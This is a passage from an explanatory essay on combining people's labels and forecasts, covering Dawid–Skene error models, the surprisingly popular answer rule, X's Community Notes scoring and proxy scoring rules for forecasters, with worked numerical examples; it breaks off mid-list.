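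Romney and colleagues applied this check to interviews in a Guatemalan town about 27 diseases. When 24 people said which diseases were contagious, one factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for only 8%. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores on the first. They concluded that the townspeople had no coherent shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies, although a majority vote would still have labelled all 27 diseases.

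Passing this test shows that people share a set of beliefs, but the beliefs may be false. The answer key is correct for an anthropologist who wants to record what the town believes, but it may be wrong for a doctor who wants to know which diseases are contagious.

### Truth and error can trade places

Neither method can determine from the votes alone which of two opposite sets of answers is correct. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016) show in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* that if you swap the right and wrong answers to a set of two-choice questions, and swap each rater's chance of being right with their chance of being wrong, the observed votes remain exactly as likely.

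In the email example, suppose the emails estimated to be spam are really genuine, and vice versa. Rater A, who seemed to label 80% of the spam and 60% of the genuine emails correctly, would then be right about only 40% of the spam and 20% of the genuine emails. This reading fits the table of votes equally well. The same happens in cultural consensus theory, where the rate at which two people's answers match gives only the product of their competences, which is the same for −0.9 and −0.8 as for 0.9 and 0.8.

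Researchers have to choose between the two accounts before they see any data. Shah and colleagues note that several earlier papers assume the average rater does better than chance. Romney and colleagues rule out negative competence. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts its estimates from the assumption that nearly every rater labels nearly every item correctly. This worked better than the best of 30 random starts and kept the estimates near the account in which raters are usually right. Starting from vote shares has a similar effect. All of these approaches assume from the start that most raters are right, so their results can't count as evidence for it.

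For a whole dataset, the assumption is usually reasonable. Passonneau and Carpenter say that the method can't separate "the truth from the lies" if too many raters are adversarial, but they found no sign of adversarial raters in their own data. The greater danger is that most raters are right in general but wrong on one group of questions. Shah and colleagues allow some questions to be harder than others, but they assume that every worker has at least a 50% chance of answering each one correctly, citing evidence that online workers at worst answer at random. That assumption fits careless workers but not Koriat's students, who were right only 23% of the time on the questions that misled most of them.

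*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a model called GLAD that also accounts for difficulty. It sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × easiness)). If both numbers are positive, that chance falls towards 50% as items get harder, but never below it. The model can therefore represent a question that makes people guess, but not one that leads them to the same wrong answer.

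### How a correct minority loses influence

Of the 100 invented scans in the earlier example, 30 show late-stage disease, 20 show early-stage disease and 50 are healthy. Three raters learned from the textbook that leaves out the early stage, so they call the 20 early-stage scans healthy. This time the other two raters are specialists who recognise both stages. All five raters label the other 80 scans correctly.

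The specialists label all 100 scans correctly, and the textbook raters label 80 correctly. But the majority label is "healthy" for every early-stage scan. The textbook raters therefore match the majority label on all 100 scans, while the specialists appear to have raised 20 false alarms.

The Dawid–Skene method makes this worse. Its first guess gives each early-stage scan a 40% chance of showing disease, because two of the five raters said so. The next step is to estimate the error tables:

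| | Disease labelled as disease | Healthy labelled as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Each textbook rater | 79% | 100% |
| Each specialist | 100% | 81% |

With these tables, the chance that an early-stage scan shows disease falls to 13%, and after another round to 0.4%. The model now gives near certainty to the wrong answer, whereas a plain vote would have recorded a 3–2 split, which might have led someone to look again.

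This happens because the model assumes that raters err independently, so it counts the textbook raters' agreement as three separate observations, although a single gap in their training explains it. The same problem can affect panels of AI judges. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends Dawid–Skene for models with different error patterns, and *A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* extends it to their written answers. However, Kohli's nine models were worth only about two independent votes.

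A few known answers can reverse the result. Suppose the hospital checks 20 scans by biopsy, including six late-stage, four early-stage and ten healthy cases. The textbook raters caught six of the ten patients with disease, and the specialists caught all ten. To avoid rates of exactly 0% or 100%, the hospital adds one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary mistake to each count. A textbook rater's chance of detecting disease is then 7/12, and every other accuracy rate is 11/12. When the three textbook raters say "healthy" and the two specialists say "disease", the chance of disease is now 92%.

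This works only if the biopsies include some early-stage cases. If the hospital checked only late-stage and healthy scans, all five raters would appear equally accurate, and the combined label would still follow the textbook raters.

### Tests against known answers

*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) was an influential early test of whether ordinary people's combined labels could replace an expert's. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to do five language tasks that experts had already done. Ten people labelled each item, and the 21,690 labels cost about $26 in total.

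In two of the tasks, workers rated the emotions in news headlines and the similarity of pairs of words. On the headlines, the average of four workers' ratings matched the experts about as well as one expert matched the others. Two workers were enough to match one expert on anger, but even ten fell slightly short on fear. Because the ratings were compared with experts' opinions, these results show that workers could stand in for an expert, but not that their ratings were correct.

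On the remaining three tasks, the majority vote of ten workers matched the expert label on 89.7% of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, 94% of questions about which of two events came first, and 99.4% of questions about which sense of "president" a passage used. Snow and colleagues then used some of the expert labels to estimate each worker's error table, and tested the resulting weights on other items. Weighting the votes raised accuracy over a plain vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on the event task.

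Estimating the error tables without any expert labels can also help, though the gain depends on the task. These are the results for four collections of items that online workers had labelled:

| What the workers judged | Labels per item | Majority vote correct | Dawid–Skene correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two listings describe the same product | 3 | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| Whether a tweet is positive about a company | 20 | 93.3% | 96.0% |
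| How relevant a document is to a topic | 4.9 on average | 54.2% | 61.3% |
| How adult a website's content is | 8.4 on average | 36.0% | 36.0% |

The product listings show why a full error table can be better than a single accuracy figure. Workers found it easy to recognise different products, because one mismatch was enough. Confirming that two listings described the same product was harder, because every detail had to match. A worker's "same" was therefore stronger evidence than a worker's "different", but a plain vote gives them equal weight.

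Estimating error tables did not improve the results on the websites. More complicated models, including those that estimate each item's difficulty, didn't consistently do better than Dawid–Skene on any of the four collections. When workers rated the strength of an emotion on a numerical scale, the plain average did better than every method that weighted the workers.

Known answers also helped less than the biopsy example might suggest. In simulations on three of the four collections, starting Dawid–Skene with 20 known answers per worker changed its accuracy by −0.1 to +1.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the known answers only set the starting estimates, which later rounds could overwrite. Another is that many ordinary datasets may lack a large group of experts whom the majority outvotes.

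### Errors in the answer key

All these tests depend on the answer key, which often comes from a few people and can be wrong. On the "president" task, the majority of workers disagreed with the expert label on one of 177 passages. That passage was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, but the key labeled "president" as the head of a company. Nine of the ten workers chose another sense. Snow and colleagues checked the passage, found the key was wrong, and raised the workers' score to 100%.

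On the *Spartacus* question, the majority also contradicted the answer key, but the key was right. A lopsided vote against the key is therefore a good reason to check an item, but not enough reason to change it. An audit that looks only at such conflicts will miss items on which the crowd and the key have the same wrong answer, so the number of errors it finds is a minimum.

Errors in an answer key can change how AI models rank on a test. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them, always because the people who wrote it made a common mistake. A model that answers every question correctly scores 950. A second model that makes the same 50 mistakes and gets another 30 questions wrong scores 970, so it ranks higher despite giving 80 wrong answers. The closer models get to perfect scores, the more their ranking depends on the errors in the key.

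### Discussion instead of voting

Raters can also talk to settle on one label. Raykar and colleagues note that medical imaging teams without a clear majority often ask an adjudicator, a more senior expert, to make the final decision.

The main advantage of discussion is that people can give reasons. In the example with the 100 scans, a specialist could point to the early sign of disease and explain why it matters, and three colleagues who had never learned about it might change their minds. No formula can take those reasons into account if it has only the labels. Duggan's radiologists had overlooked some fractures but accepted them when someone pointed them out.

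It is harder to show that discussion produces more accurate labels overall. Krause and colleagues, for example, judged their retina specialists' votes against the same specialists' discussed grades, which assumes that the discussed grades were correct. Discussion also has risks that a vote avoids. The three textbook raters might persuade the specialists, and Koriat found that groups became less accurate after discussion on questions that most individuals got wrong. Using an adjudicator has a similar weakness, because any gap in that one person's knowledge affects every disputed label.

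Discussion is most useful when someone can show the others evidence, such as a break in a bone or a measurement. If the raters can only restate their impressions, the final label may mostly depend on who is more senior or more persistent. Discussion is also expensive, so teams often use it only for disputed items and don't correct mistakes that all the raters agreed on.

### When raters disagree for good reasons

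The methods so far treat disagreement as error, but Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that some labels, such as judgments of sentiment or art, have no objective ground truth. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, 34 people labelled election posts. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.62, and their labels depended partly on their background, including their politics. Combinations of language models reached 0.70. If people disagree because they hold different views about what counts as hate speech, the models' higher agreement doesn't make their labels more correct.

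Suppose 60% of the people who might rate a post would call it hate speech. A majority of three people chosen at random would call it hate speech only 65% of the time, so the label depends heavily on who is chosen. A very large panel would nearly always choose "hate speech". The label would be more stable, but it would not show that 40% of people disagree.

Developers can instead keep the whole distribution of labels and train a model on it directly. Raykar and colleagues explain that a label with a probability of 0.8 can be represented by ten copies of the item, eight with that label and two with the other.

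A Dawid–Skene estimate expresses uncertainty about a single fact, while a distribution of opinion describes how people differ. A 67% chance that an email is spam should move towards 0% or 100% as good evidence comes in. If 67% of people find a joke offensive, asking more people makes that figure more precise but doesn't push it towards 0% or 100%. Applying Dawid–Skene to the joke would be a mistake, because it would estimate high error rates for people in the minority and give their labels less weight.

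An organisation can choose between the two approaches by asking whether any check could settle the question. A biopsy can show whether a lesion is cancerous, so a split among dermatologists is a reason to find out more. No such check exists for the joke. If raters may have misread the item, asking them to explain or repeat their labels can help show whether they did. Either way, the organisation should store each person's labels, because nobody can recover them from the majority answer.

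When disagreement is real, "accuracy" needs a new meaning. If 60% of raters call a post hate speech, no single label can match more than 60% of them, so a classifier that agrees with a randomly chosen rater 60% of the time has done as well as any classifier could. A better test is whether it predicts the split. Let p be the share of people who would choose the label and q the classifier's prediction of that share. The expected Brier score against one randomly chosen rater is:

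p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the classifier's error in predicting the split. The second comes from people's disagreement, and no classifier can reduce it. For a 60–40 split, a perfect prediction of 60% scores 0.24, while a prediction of 100% scores 0.40. This kind of accuracy is relative to a particular group of people, so a classifier that predicts one community's judgments perfectly can still be badly wrong about another's.

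## Finding the questions on which the majority is wrong

Votes alone can't show whether a minority knows something that the majority doesn't. Some methods therefore collect more than an answer from each person, or take into account which people agree with each other.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. Its rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. The rule needs no known answers and no record of how people did on other questions.

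Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is larger and more famous. Suppose 100 people answer:

- 65 say yes, and on average they expect 90% of people to say yes.
- 35 say no. They know about Harrisburg but realise that many people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes.

The average predicted share of "yes" votes is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83%. Only 65% vote "yes", so "yes" is less popular than predicted. "No" gets 35% of the votes against a predicted 17%, so the rule picks "no".

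Real answers can look much like this. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) reports figures for a similar question, whether Seattle is the capital of Washington state. It isn't, but 68% of people said yes. The average prediction of that share was 89%, so the rule correctly chose "no".

The rule sometimes selects the majority's answer. When asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, most people correctly say "yes", and they predict fewer "yes" votes than there are, so the rule selects "yes".

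The result depends on what the people who know the truth predict. If the 35 people had assumed that Harrisburg was common knowledge and expected only 10% to say yes, the average prediction would have been 62%. "Yes" would then have been surprisingly popular, and the rule would have picked the wrong answer. For the rule to work, some people must both know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found this pattern among language models, and the rule brought no consistent gain for them.

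The rule could find the right answer in the earlier example, where three textbook-trained raters outvoted two specialists on early-stage scans. Suppose the textbook-trained raters expect everyone to say "healthy", while the specialists know about the gap in the textbook and expect 60% to say it. The average prediction is 84%, but only 60% say "healthy", so the rule picks "disease". The Dawid–Skene method had put the chance of disease at 0.4%. But if none of the five raters recognised the disease, the rule would fail too, because an answer that nobody gives can't be more popular than predicted.

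### Why the rule works in theory

Prelec and colleagues imagine two possible worlds. In the actual world, Philadelphia is not the capital and 60% of people say it is. In the other world it is the capital, and 90% say so. People know both percentages but not which world they live in. Someone who thinks there is a probability c that Philadelphia is the capital should predict:

share saying yes = 0.9c + 0.6(1 − c) = 0.6 + 0.3c

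Everyone predicts that more than 60% will say "yes", except people who are certain that Philadelphia is not the capital. Fewer people therefore say "yes" than the average prediction, so the rule picks "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say "yes", the average prediction would be below 90%, and the rule would pick "yes".

The argument works only if an answer is more popular when it is true than when it is false. This holds if people weigh their evidence correctly. People who vote "yes" give "yes" a higher probability than people who vote "no" do, and if those probabilities are accurate, "yes" votes must be more common when "yes" is true.

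Real people rarely know how a crowd would vote in each of two worlds, but the rule can tolerate some confusion. For example, if everyone finds the prediction too hard and says 50%, the rule gives the same answer as a majority vote. But it can't correct evidence that misleads everybody. Prelec and colleagues guarantee only the best answer given the available evidence.

### What confidence can and cannot add

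A simpler idea is to ask people how sure they are and give confident people more weight. This helps when people who are right are more confident, but on a two-choice question it cannot overturn a large enough majority. Confidence usually runs from 50%, for a guess, to 100%, so if each vote counts in proportion to confidence, someone who is certain counts only twice as much as someone who is guessing. A majority of more than two-thirds therefore always wins. On the Seattle question, "yes" would have won by 34 to 32 even if everyone who said yes had been guessing and everyone who said no had been certain.

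A formula that gives certainty more weight could overturn larger majorities, but Prelec and colleagues prove that no formula based only on votes and confidence can always find the right answer. They construct two questions on which ideally rational people give the same votes with the same confidence, although the correct answers are opposite:

| | Philadelphia question | Columbia question |
|---|---|---|
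| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, so any formula that uses only those rows must give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong. The predictions differ because people start with different background knowledge. Everyone knows that Philadelphia is famous, so they expect many people to say yes even if it isn't the capital.

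Weighting votes by confidence increases the wrong answer's share on the misleading questions Koriat studied, because people tend to be surer when they are wrong. If 65 people give the wrong answer with 80% confidence and 35 give the right one with 65% confidence, weighting raises the wrong answer's share from 65% to about 70%.

In *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026) had 503 people judge whether news headlines were accurate. More confident judgments were more likely to be right, but people who were more confident in general were more likely to be wrong. An organisation that weights votes by confidence should therefore ask people how sure they are of each answer, not how good they think they are at such questions.

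### Tests on questions with known answers

Prelec and colleagues tested their rule on 490 items in four areas:

- **State capitals:** Three groups of 32 to 51 people judged 50 statements, each of which said that a state's largest city was its capital. The rule made 48% fewer errors than a majority vote.
- **General knowledge:** 39 online workers judged 80 statements, such as "Japan has the world's highest life expectancy". The rule made 14% fewer errors.
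- **Skin lesions:** 25 dermatologists judged from photographs whether lesions were benign or malignant. Biopsies had settled the true answer for all 80.
- **Art prices:** 20 art professionals and 20 graduate students judged whether each of 90 modern artworks was worth more than $30,000.

Across all the items, the rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. Where people had rated their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22% fewer errors than choosing the answer with the higher average confidence, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

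The art prices show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. Most artworks are cheap, so someone who doesn't recognise a piece can sensibly guess that it is cheap. But everyone uses this fact, and a vote counts it once per person. The average professional had a 30% chance of calling a $100,000 artwork expensive, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. People predicted few votes for "expensive", so about 25% of the votes was enough for the surprisingly popular rule to choose it.

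Results on these questions don't show how much the rule would help with ordinary questions. The researchers chose the general-knowledge statements so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them, and the state-capital format invites a particular mistake. If a majority is already right 95% of the time, the rule has few errors to correct and many correct answers it could overturn.

A larger collection of school science questions better shows performance on less misleading material. For *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) wrote 500 true-or-false statements at five levels of difficulty, from "Omnivores only eat meat" to statements about electromagnetic waves. Each of 459 online workers judged 100 of them. The same researchers later developed a version of the surprisingly popular rule that uses probabilities instead of votes,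 so that better-informed people should always have more influence. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) reports that this version did better than the original rule on these statements.

Another method trusts whichever side better predicts what everyone else thinks. In an example from Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, six people give an average probability of 60% that a statement is true. The four who think it is true had expected an average of 75%, and the two who think it is false had expected 55%. The two were closer, so the method picks "false". Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on the science statements and on 50 state-capital statements that 89 people had judged:

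| Method | Errors on 50 state capitals | Errors on 500 science statements |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 24 | 114 |
| Side with higher average confidence | 11 | 90 |
| Surprisingly popular answer | 7 | 81 |
| Side that better predicts others | 2 | 79 |

The surprisingly popular rule removed about 70% of the majority's errors on the capitals but only about 30% on the science statements. Choosing the more confident side also helped on both, so confidence can be useful on some sets of misleading questions. The two methods that use predictions were almost equally accurate on the science statements, and the newer one was slightly worse at two of the three hardest levels. At those levels, there may be nobody who knows both the answer and how many other people know it.

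Martinie and colleagues use predictions to weight individuals instead. A person's weight is the gap between their own probability and the average they expect from others. Suppose three people each say 85% and expect an average of 80%, while a fourth says 20% and expects 75%. The fourth person's weight is 55 and each of the others' is 5, so the combined probability is 34%, compared with a plain average of 69%. On the science statements, a version that also pushed the result towards 0% or 100% improved the average Brier score by about 0.06 over a plain average, even when the plain average was pushed in the same way. The risk is that the formula gives more weight to anyone who expects to disagree with others, whether expert or crank, so it depends on experts being more common than cranks among those people.

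### Tests on events that have not happened yet

Nobody knows who will win a future game, so a minority can at best have better evidence than the majority. Lee and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on all 256 regular-season games of American professional football in 2017. Each week, they asked 100 online workers to pick the winners, rate their confidence and estimate how many others would agree. Their main analysis used only the workers who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", about 18 a week.

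Lee, Danileiko and Vi first reported that the surprisingly popular rule had picked 174 winners, slightly more than the 172.5 for a majority vote, with ties counted as half. Their *Corrigendum for “Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method”* fixed a coding error and lowered the rule's figure to 170, slightly below the majority vote's. The rule still did better than 69 of 94 media experts, but so did the majority vote. These results came from a subgroup of workers that the researchers chose after looking at the data, and the rule did much worse with all the workers.

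Individual games show how the rule can go right or wrong. Only 42% of the self-described experts picked the Seattle Seahawks to beat the Philadelphia Eagles, but the average prediction was that 34% would, so the rule chose the Seahawks, who won. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% picked the Browns and the average prediction was that 20% would. The rule chose the Browns because of that two-point gap, but the Steelers won. With about 18 people, one vote moves the result by more than five points, so a two-point gap could easily be noise.

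Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three further studies and registered their plans in advance. They used knowledge quizzes to identify experts instead of relying only on people's opinions of themselves. The table shows the share of correct predictions:

| Events | Group | Majority vote | Confidence-weighted vote | Surprisingly popular |
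|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games | All students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 216 football games | Top fifth on the quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All online workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races | Self-described experts | 77.3% | 76.4% | 71.8% |
| 110 US election races | Perfect quiz scores | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

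The rule did best in all three groups with tested knowledge, but its lead over the majority was only 2.5 football games, 3.5 election races and 6.5 basketball games. Among the self-described election experts, it was clearly worse than a majority vote. The website FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts beat every crowd method in all three studies, so anyone with good data on past games or polls would have done better using that data.

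Small studies can miss a real advantage. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues in which the rule was better, a study with 50 questions and 30 people showed a statistically significant advantage only 40% of the time. But the rule's gains on future events have so far been small, so an organisation should test it on its own questions before letting it replace a majority forecast. A large gap between votes and predictions may be more useful as a reason to look at a question again. Someone can also manipulate the rule, helping a favoured answer by predicting that few people will choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme designed to reward honest answers.

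### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Another way to detect a misleading majority is to look at who is in it. On the social media site X, Community Notes lets users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. To decide which notes to show everyone, X looks for those that people with different viewpoints find helpful, not simply those with the most votes.

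Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) describe the basic model in *Birdwatch*, which was the programme's original name. A rating is 1 for "helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", with 0.5 for answers in between. The model predicts each rating as:

rating = μ + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater term is higher for people who rate most notes as helpful, and the note term is higher for notes that get more support than viewpoints can explain. Each viewpoint is a positive or negative number. When a rater's viewpoint and a note's viewpoint have the same sign, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The model estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics, so people who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints.

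In the published model, a note counts as helpful if its note term is at least 0.40. Suppose 800 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 200 have a viewpoint of −1, the overall mean is 0.20 and all the rater terms are zero. Two notes get these ratings:

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" among the 800 | 95% | 65% |
| "Helpful" among the 200 | 5% | 65% |
| "Helpful" among all 1,000 | 77% | 65% |
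| Note viewpoint | 0.45 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Note A would win a vote, but only note B passes. For note A, 0.20 + note term + note viewpoint must equal 0.95 for the large camp, and 0.20 + note term − note viewpoint must equal 0.05 for the small one. Adding the two equations and dividing by two gives 0.20 + note term = 0.50, so the note term is 0.30. The calculation doesn't include the sizes of the camps, so note A would still fail if the large camp had 8,000 members with the same opinions.

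This result depends on the model placing the camps at equal distances from zero. The ratings alone don't determine where zero is, because the model could shift every rater's viewpoint by the same amount, adjust the note terms and make the same predictions. To settle on one solution, the model penalises large values, more heavily for note terms than for viewpoints. This favours solutions that explain support by viewpoint where possible. But the middle still depends on who rates notes, and it may differ from the middle of the wider public.

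### Crowds compared with professional fact-checkers

Community Notes is designed to find notes that different groups consider helpful, which is not the same as finding accurate ones. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether balanced crowds can judge accuracy. It used 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated articles from only the headline and first sentence or so. The average ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans correlated with the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another.

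This is a good result for people who spent so little time on each article, but the professionals often disagreed with one another, so matching their level of agreement is not a very demanding standard. The study also measured agreement with experts, not with an independently known truth.

*Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation* (2024) found that 97.5% of a sample of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But the sample contained only notes that had passed X's test for publication, so it doesn't show how many accurate notes failed because one camp disliked them.

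These results also don't show that crowds can replace professionals. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) found that notes cite fact-checking organisations up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. Some of the crowd's accuracy may therefore come from the professionals' work, and if two camps have read the same fact-check, their agreement doesn't independently confirm it.

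Comparing opposed camps can expose mistakes that one camp makes more often than the other, but not mistakes that both share. Suppose a note "corrects" a post by saying that Australia's capital is Sydney, and 70% of each camp rates it helpful. If the overall mean is 0.20, the note's viewpoint is 0 and its note term is 0.50, so it passes easily. The model cannot distinguish this note from an accurate one with the same ratings. Asking raters to predict one another's ratings might expose the mistake, if enough of those who know the capital is Canberra expect to be outvoted.

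## Scoring forecasters against the crowd before events resolve

A crowd's forecast can also help to show which of its members forecast well. The usual method is slow, because it compares people's Brier scores after events resolve. The Good Judgment Project, a research project that supplied US intelligence agencies with forecasts of world events, ranked its forecasters at the end of each season to pick the best. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) notes that a season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. It takes roughly that many questions to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones, according to *the forecasting proficiency test*, an article by one of the project's participants.

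Some organisations have to judge forecasters before events resolve. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, give the example of an intelligence agency that wants to hire analysts who forecast well and has to assess the candidates now. Waiting also doesn't help when events resolve together. All 50 US states, for example, vote for president on the same day, so no state's result arrives in time to show whose forecasts for the other states deserve more weight.

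Witkowski and colleagues propose scoring each forecast against the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome:

proxy score = 1 − (forecast − crowd forecast)²

If one person gives an event an 80% chance and the crowd gives it 70%, that person scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, where 1 is the best possible score. The formula is one minus the Brier score, with the crowd's forecast in place of the real outcome (1 or 0). ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters, also uses crowd forecasts to score questions that haven't resolved.

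The expected Brier score is a close relative. It treats the crowd's forecast as the true chance of the event and works out what Brier score a person would get on average. If f is the person's forecast and c is the crowd's:

expected Brier score = c(1 − f)² + (1 − c)f²

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, a talk, use the example of a student who sees a 15% chance of finishing a dissertation by the end of the year. A crowd of experts says 25%. The student's Brier score will be 0.7225 if the dissertation is finished in time and 0.0225 if it isn't. Weighting these by 25% and 75% gives 0.1975. (The talk adds up the errors for both outcomes, which doubles all the figures.)

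The expected Brier score also equals (f − c)² + c(1 − c), by the same algebra as for predicting a split among raters. The c(1 − c) term is the same for everyone who answers a given question, so the expected Brier score and the proxy score rank people in the same order if they all answer the same questions. If people choose their own questions, the rankings can differ. Because c(1 − c) is larger when the crowd is unsure, someone who answers only uncertain questions will have a worse expected Brier score than someone with the same proxy score who picks easy ones.

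### When honesty gets the best score

Witkowski and colleagues prove that the proxy score is proper only if the crowd's forecast is unbiased, meaning that across events with the same true chance, the crowd's forecasts must average to that chance. If some events each have a 70% chance of happening, the crowd can forecast 60% for half of them and 80% for the other half, but not 60% for all of them.

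To see why, suppose a person reports f and the crowd's forecast varies around an average of m. The person's average squared distance from the crowd is:

(f − m)² + variance of the crowd's forecast

A forecaster controls only the (f − m)² part of the score, where f is their forecast and m is the crowd's average. This part is smallest when f equals m. If m is the true chance, the honest forecast gets the best score. But if the crowd averages 60% for events that have a 70% chance, a forecast of 60% gets the best score, even for someone who knows the chance is 70%.

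Errors in the crowd's forecast don't distort forecasters' incentives if they cancel out. For example, if the true probability is 70% and the crowd says 60% or 80% equally often, a person who says 70% is always off by 0.1, for a squared-error penalty of 0.01. A person who says 60% matches the crowd half the time and is off by 0.2 the other half, for an average penalty of 0.02.

The real outcome is an unbiased proxy too. An event with a 70% chance produces a 1 in 70% of cases and a 0 in the rest, which average 0.7. Ordinary Brier scoring is therefore a special case of proxy scoring, but luck affects it heavily. The variance of that outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, compared with 0.01 for a crowd that says 60% or 80% with equal probability. An unbiased crowd would measure skill better than the outcomes do, at least on a small number of questions.

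The proof assumes that people don't know the crowd's forecast when they give their own. If a website displays it, anyone can get a perfect score by copying it. Witkowski and colleagues also accept that any real crowd forecast will be slightly biased. They think forecasters are unlikely to know the bias well enough to exploit it. That is plausible for a one-off test, but less plausible when people see their scores week after week.

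### The penalty for being better than the crowd

Proxy scores can be unfair even if nobody tries to exploit them. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the crowd says 70%. One person says 90%, another copies the crowd, and a third says 50%.

| Forecast | Proxy score | Average score with real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 70% (copies the crowd) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
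| 50% | 0.96 | 0.75 |

With real outcomes, the accurate forecaster scores 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 when the event happens and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 when it doesn't. Weighted by the 90% chance that it happens, the expected score is 0.91, the highest possible on this question. The proxy score ranks the copier first and ties the accurate forecaster with the person who thinks the event is a coin toss, since both are 20 percentage points from the crowd.

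Proxy scores can still rank forecasters correctly. Scoring against real outcomes favours, on average, the forecast closer to the true chance, while proxy scoring favours the one closer to the crowd. The two methods disagree only if the truth and the crowd are on opposite sides of the halfway point between the forecasts. In this example, the forecasts are 90% and 70%, and the truth and the crowd are on opposite sides of 80%. But if the accurate forecaster is compared with someone who says 40%, the halfway point is 65%, and the truth and the crowd are both above it, so the proxy score ranks the accurate forecaster higher. Scoring against a roughly accurate crowd can therefore identify a bad forecaster, but it may not show which of two good ones is better.

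### Making the crowd's forecast more extreme

A plain average of people's forecasts is often too cautious, because each person knows only part of the evidence. Witkowski and colleagues explain this with a biased coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both biases equally likely. Two people each flip the coin once in private, then forecast the next flip.

Someone who sees heads should think there's an 80% chance that the coin favours heads. The chance that the next flip is heads is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If both people say 68%, their average is also 68%. But anyone who sees both forecasts can tell that the coin has landed heads twice. The odds that it favours heads are now 16 to 1, and the chance of heads on the next flip is 13/17, or about 76%.

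To correct for this, Witkowski and colleagues use the extremized mean, which pushes the average c away from 50%:

extremized mean = c^α / (c^α + (1 − c)^α)

If α is 1, the average stays the same, and larger values push it further from 50%. In the coin example, the right value is about 1.56, which turns 68% into 76%. If one person sees heads and the other sees tails, the average stays at 50%, which is also correct.

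The right value of α depends on how much evidence people share. If both people had watched the same flip, their agreement would add nothing, and α should be 1. Nobody can tell from the forecasts alone how much of the evidence is shared. Witkowski and colleagues set α to 2, the value that had worked best in earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project. That would be too high in the coin example, where it would turn 68% into 82%.

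Extremizing can remove the penalty for being better than a cautious crowd. With α at 2, a crowd average of 70% becomes 84%. A forecaster who correctly says 90% then scores 0.997, while one who says 70% scores 0.979. But extremizing increases the penalty if the crowd is on the wrong side of 50%. If an event has a 90% chance and the crowd average is 40%, extremizing lowers the crowd's forecast to 31%.

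### Correcting for the crowd's error rates

Liu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, take a different approach. They accept that the proxy is biased, estimate how often it is wrong, and adjust the scores to compensate. The proxy in their method is a yes-or-no signal from another forecaster. It has two error rates:

- e0 is the chance that the signal says "yes" when the event doesn't happen.
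- e1 is the chance that it says "no" when the event does happen.

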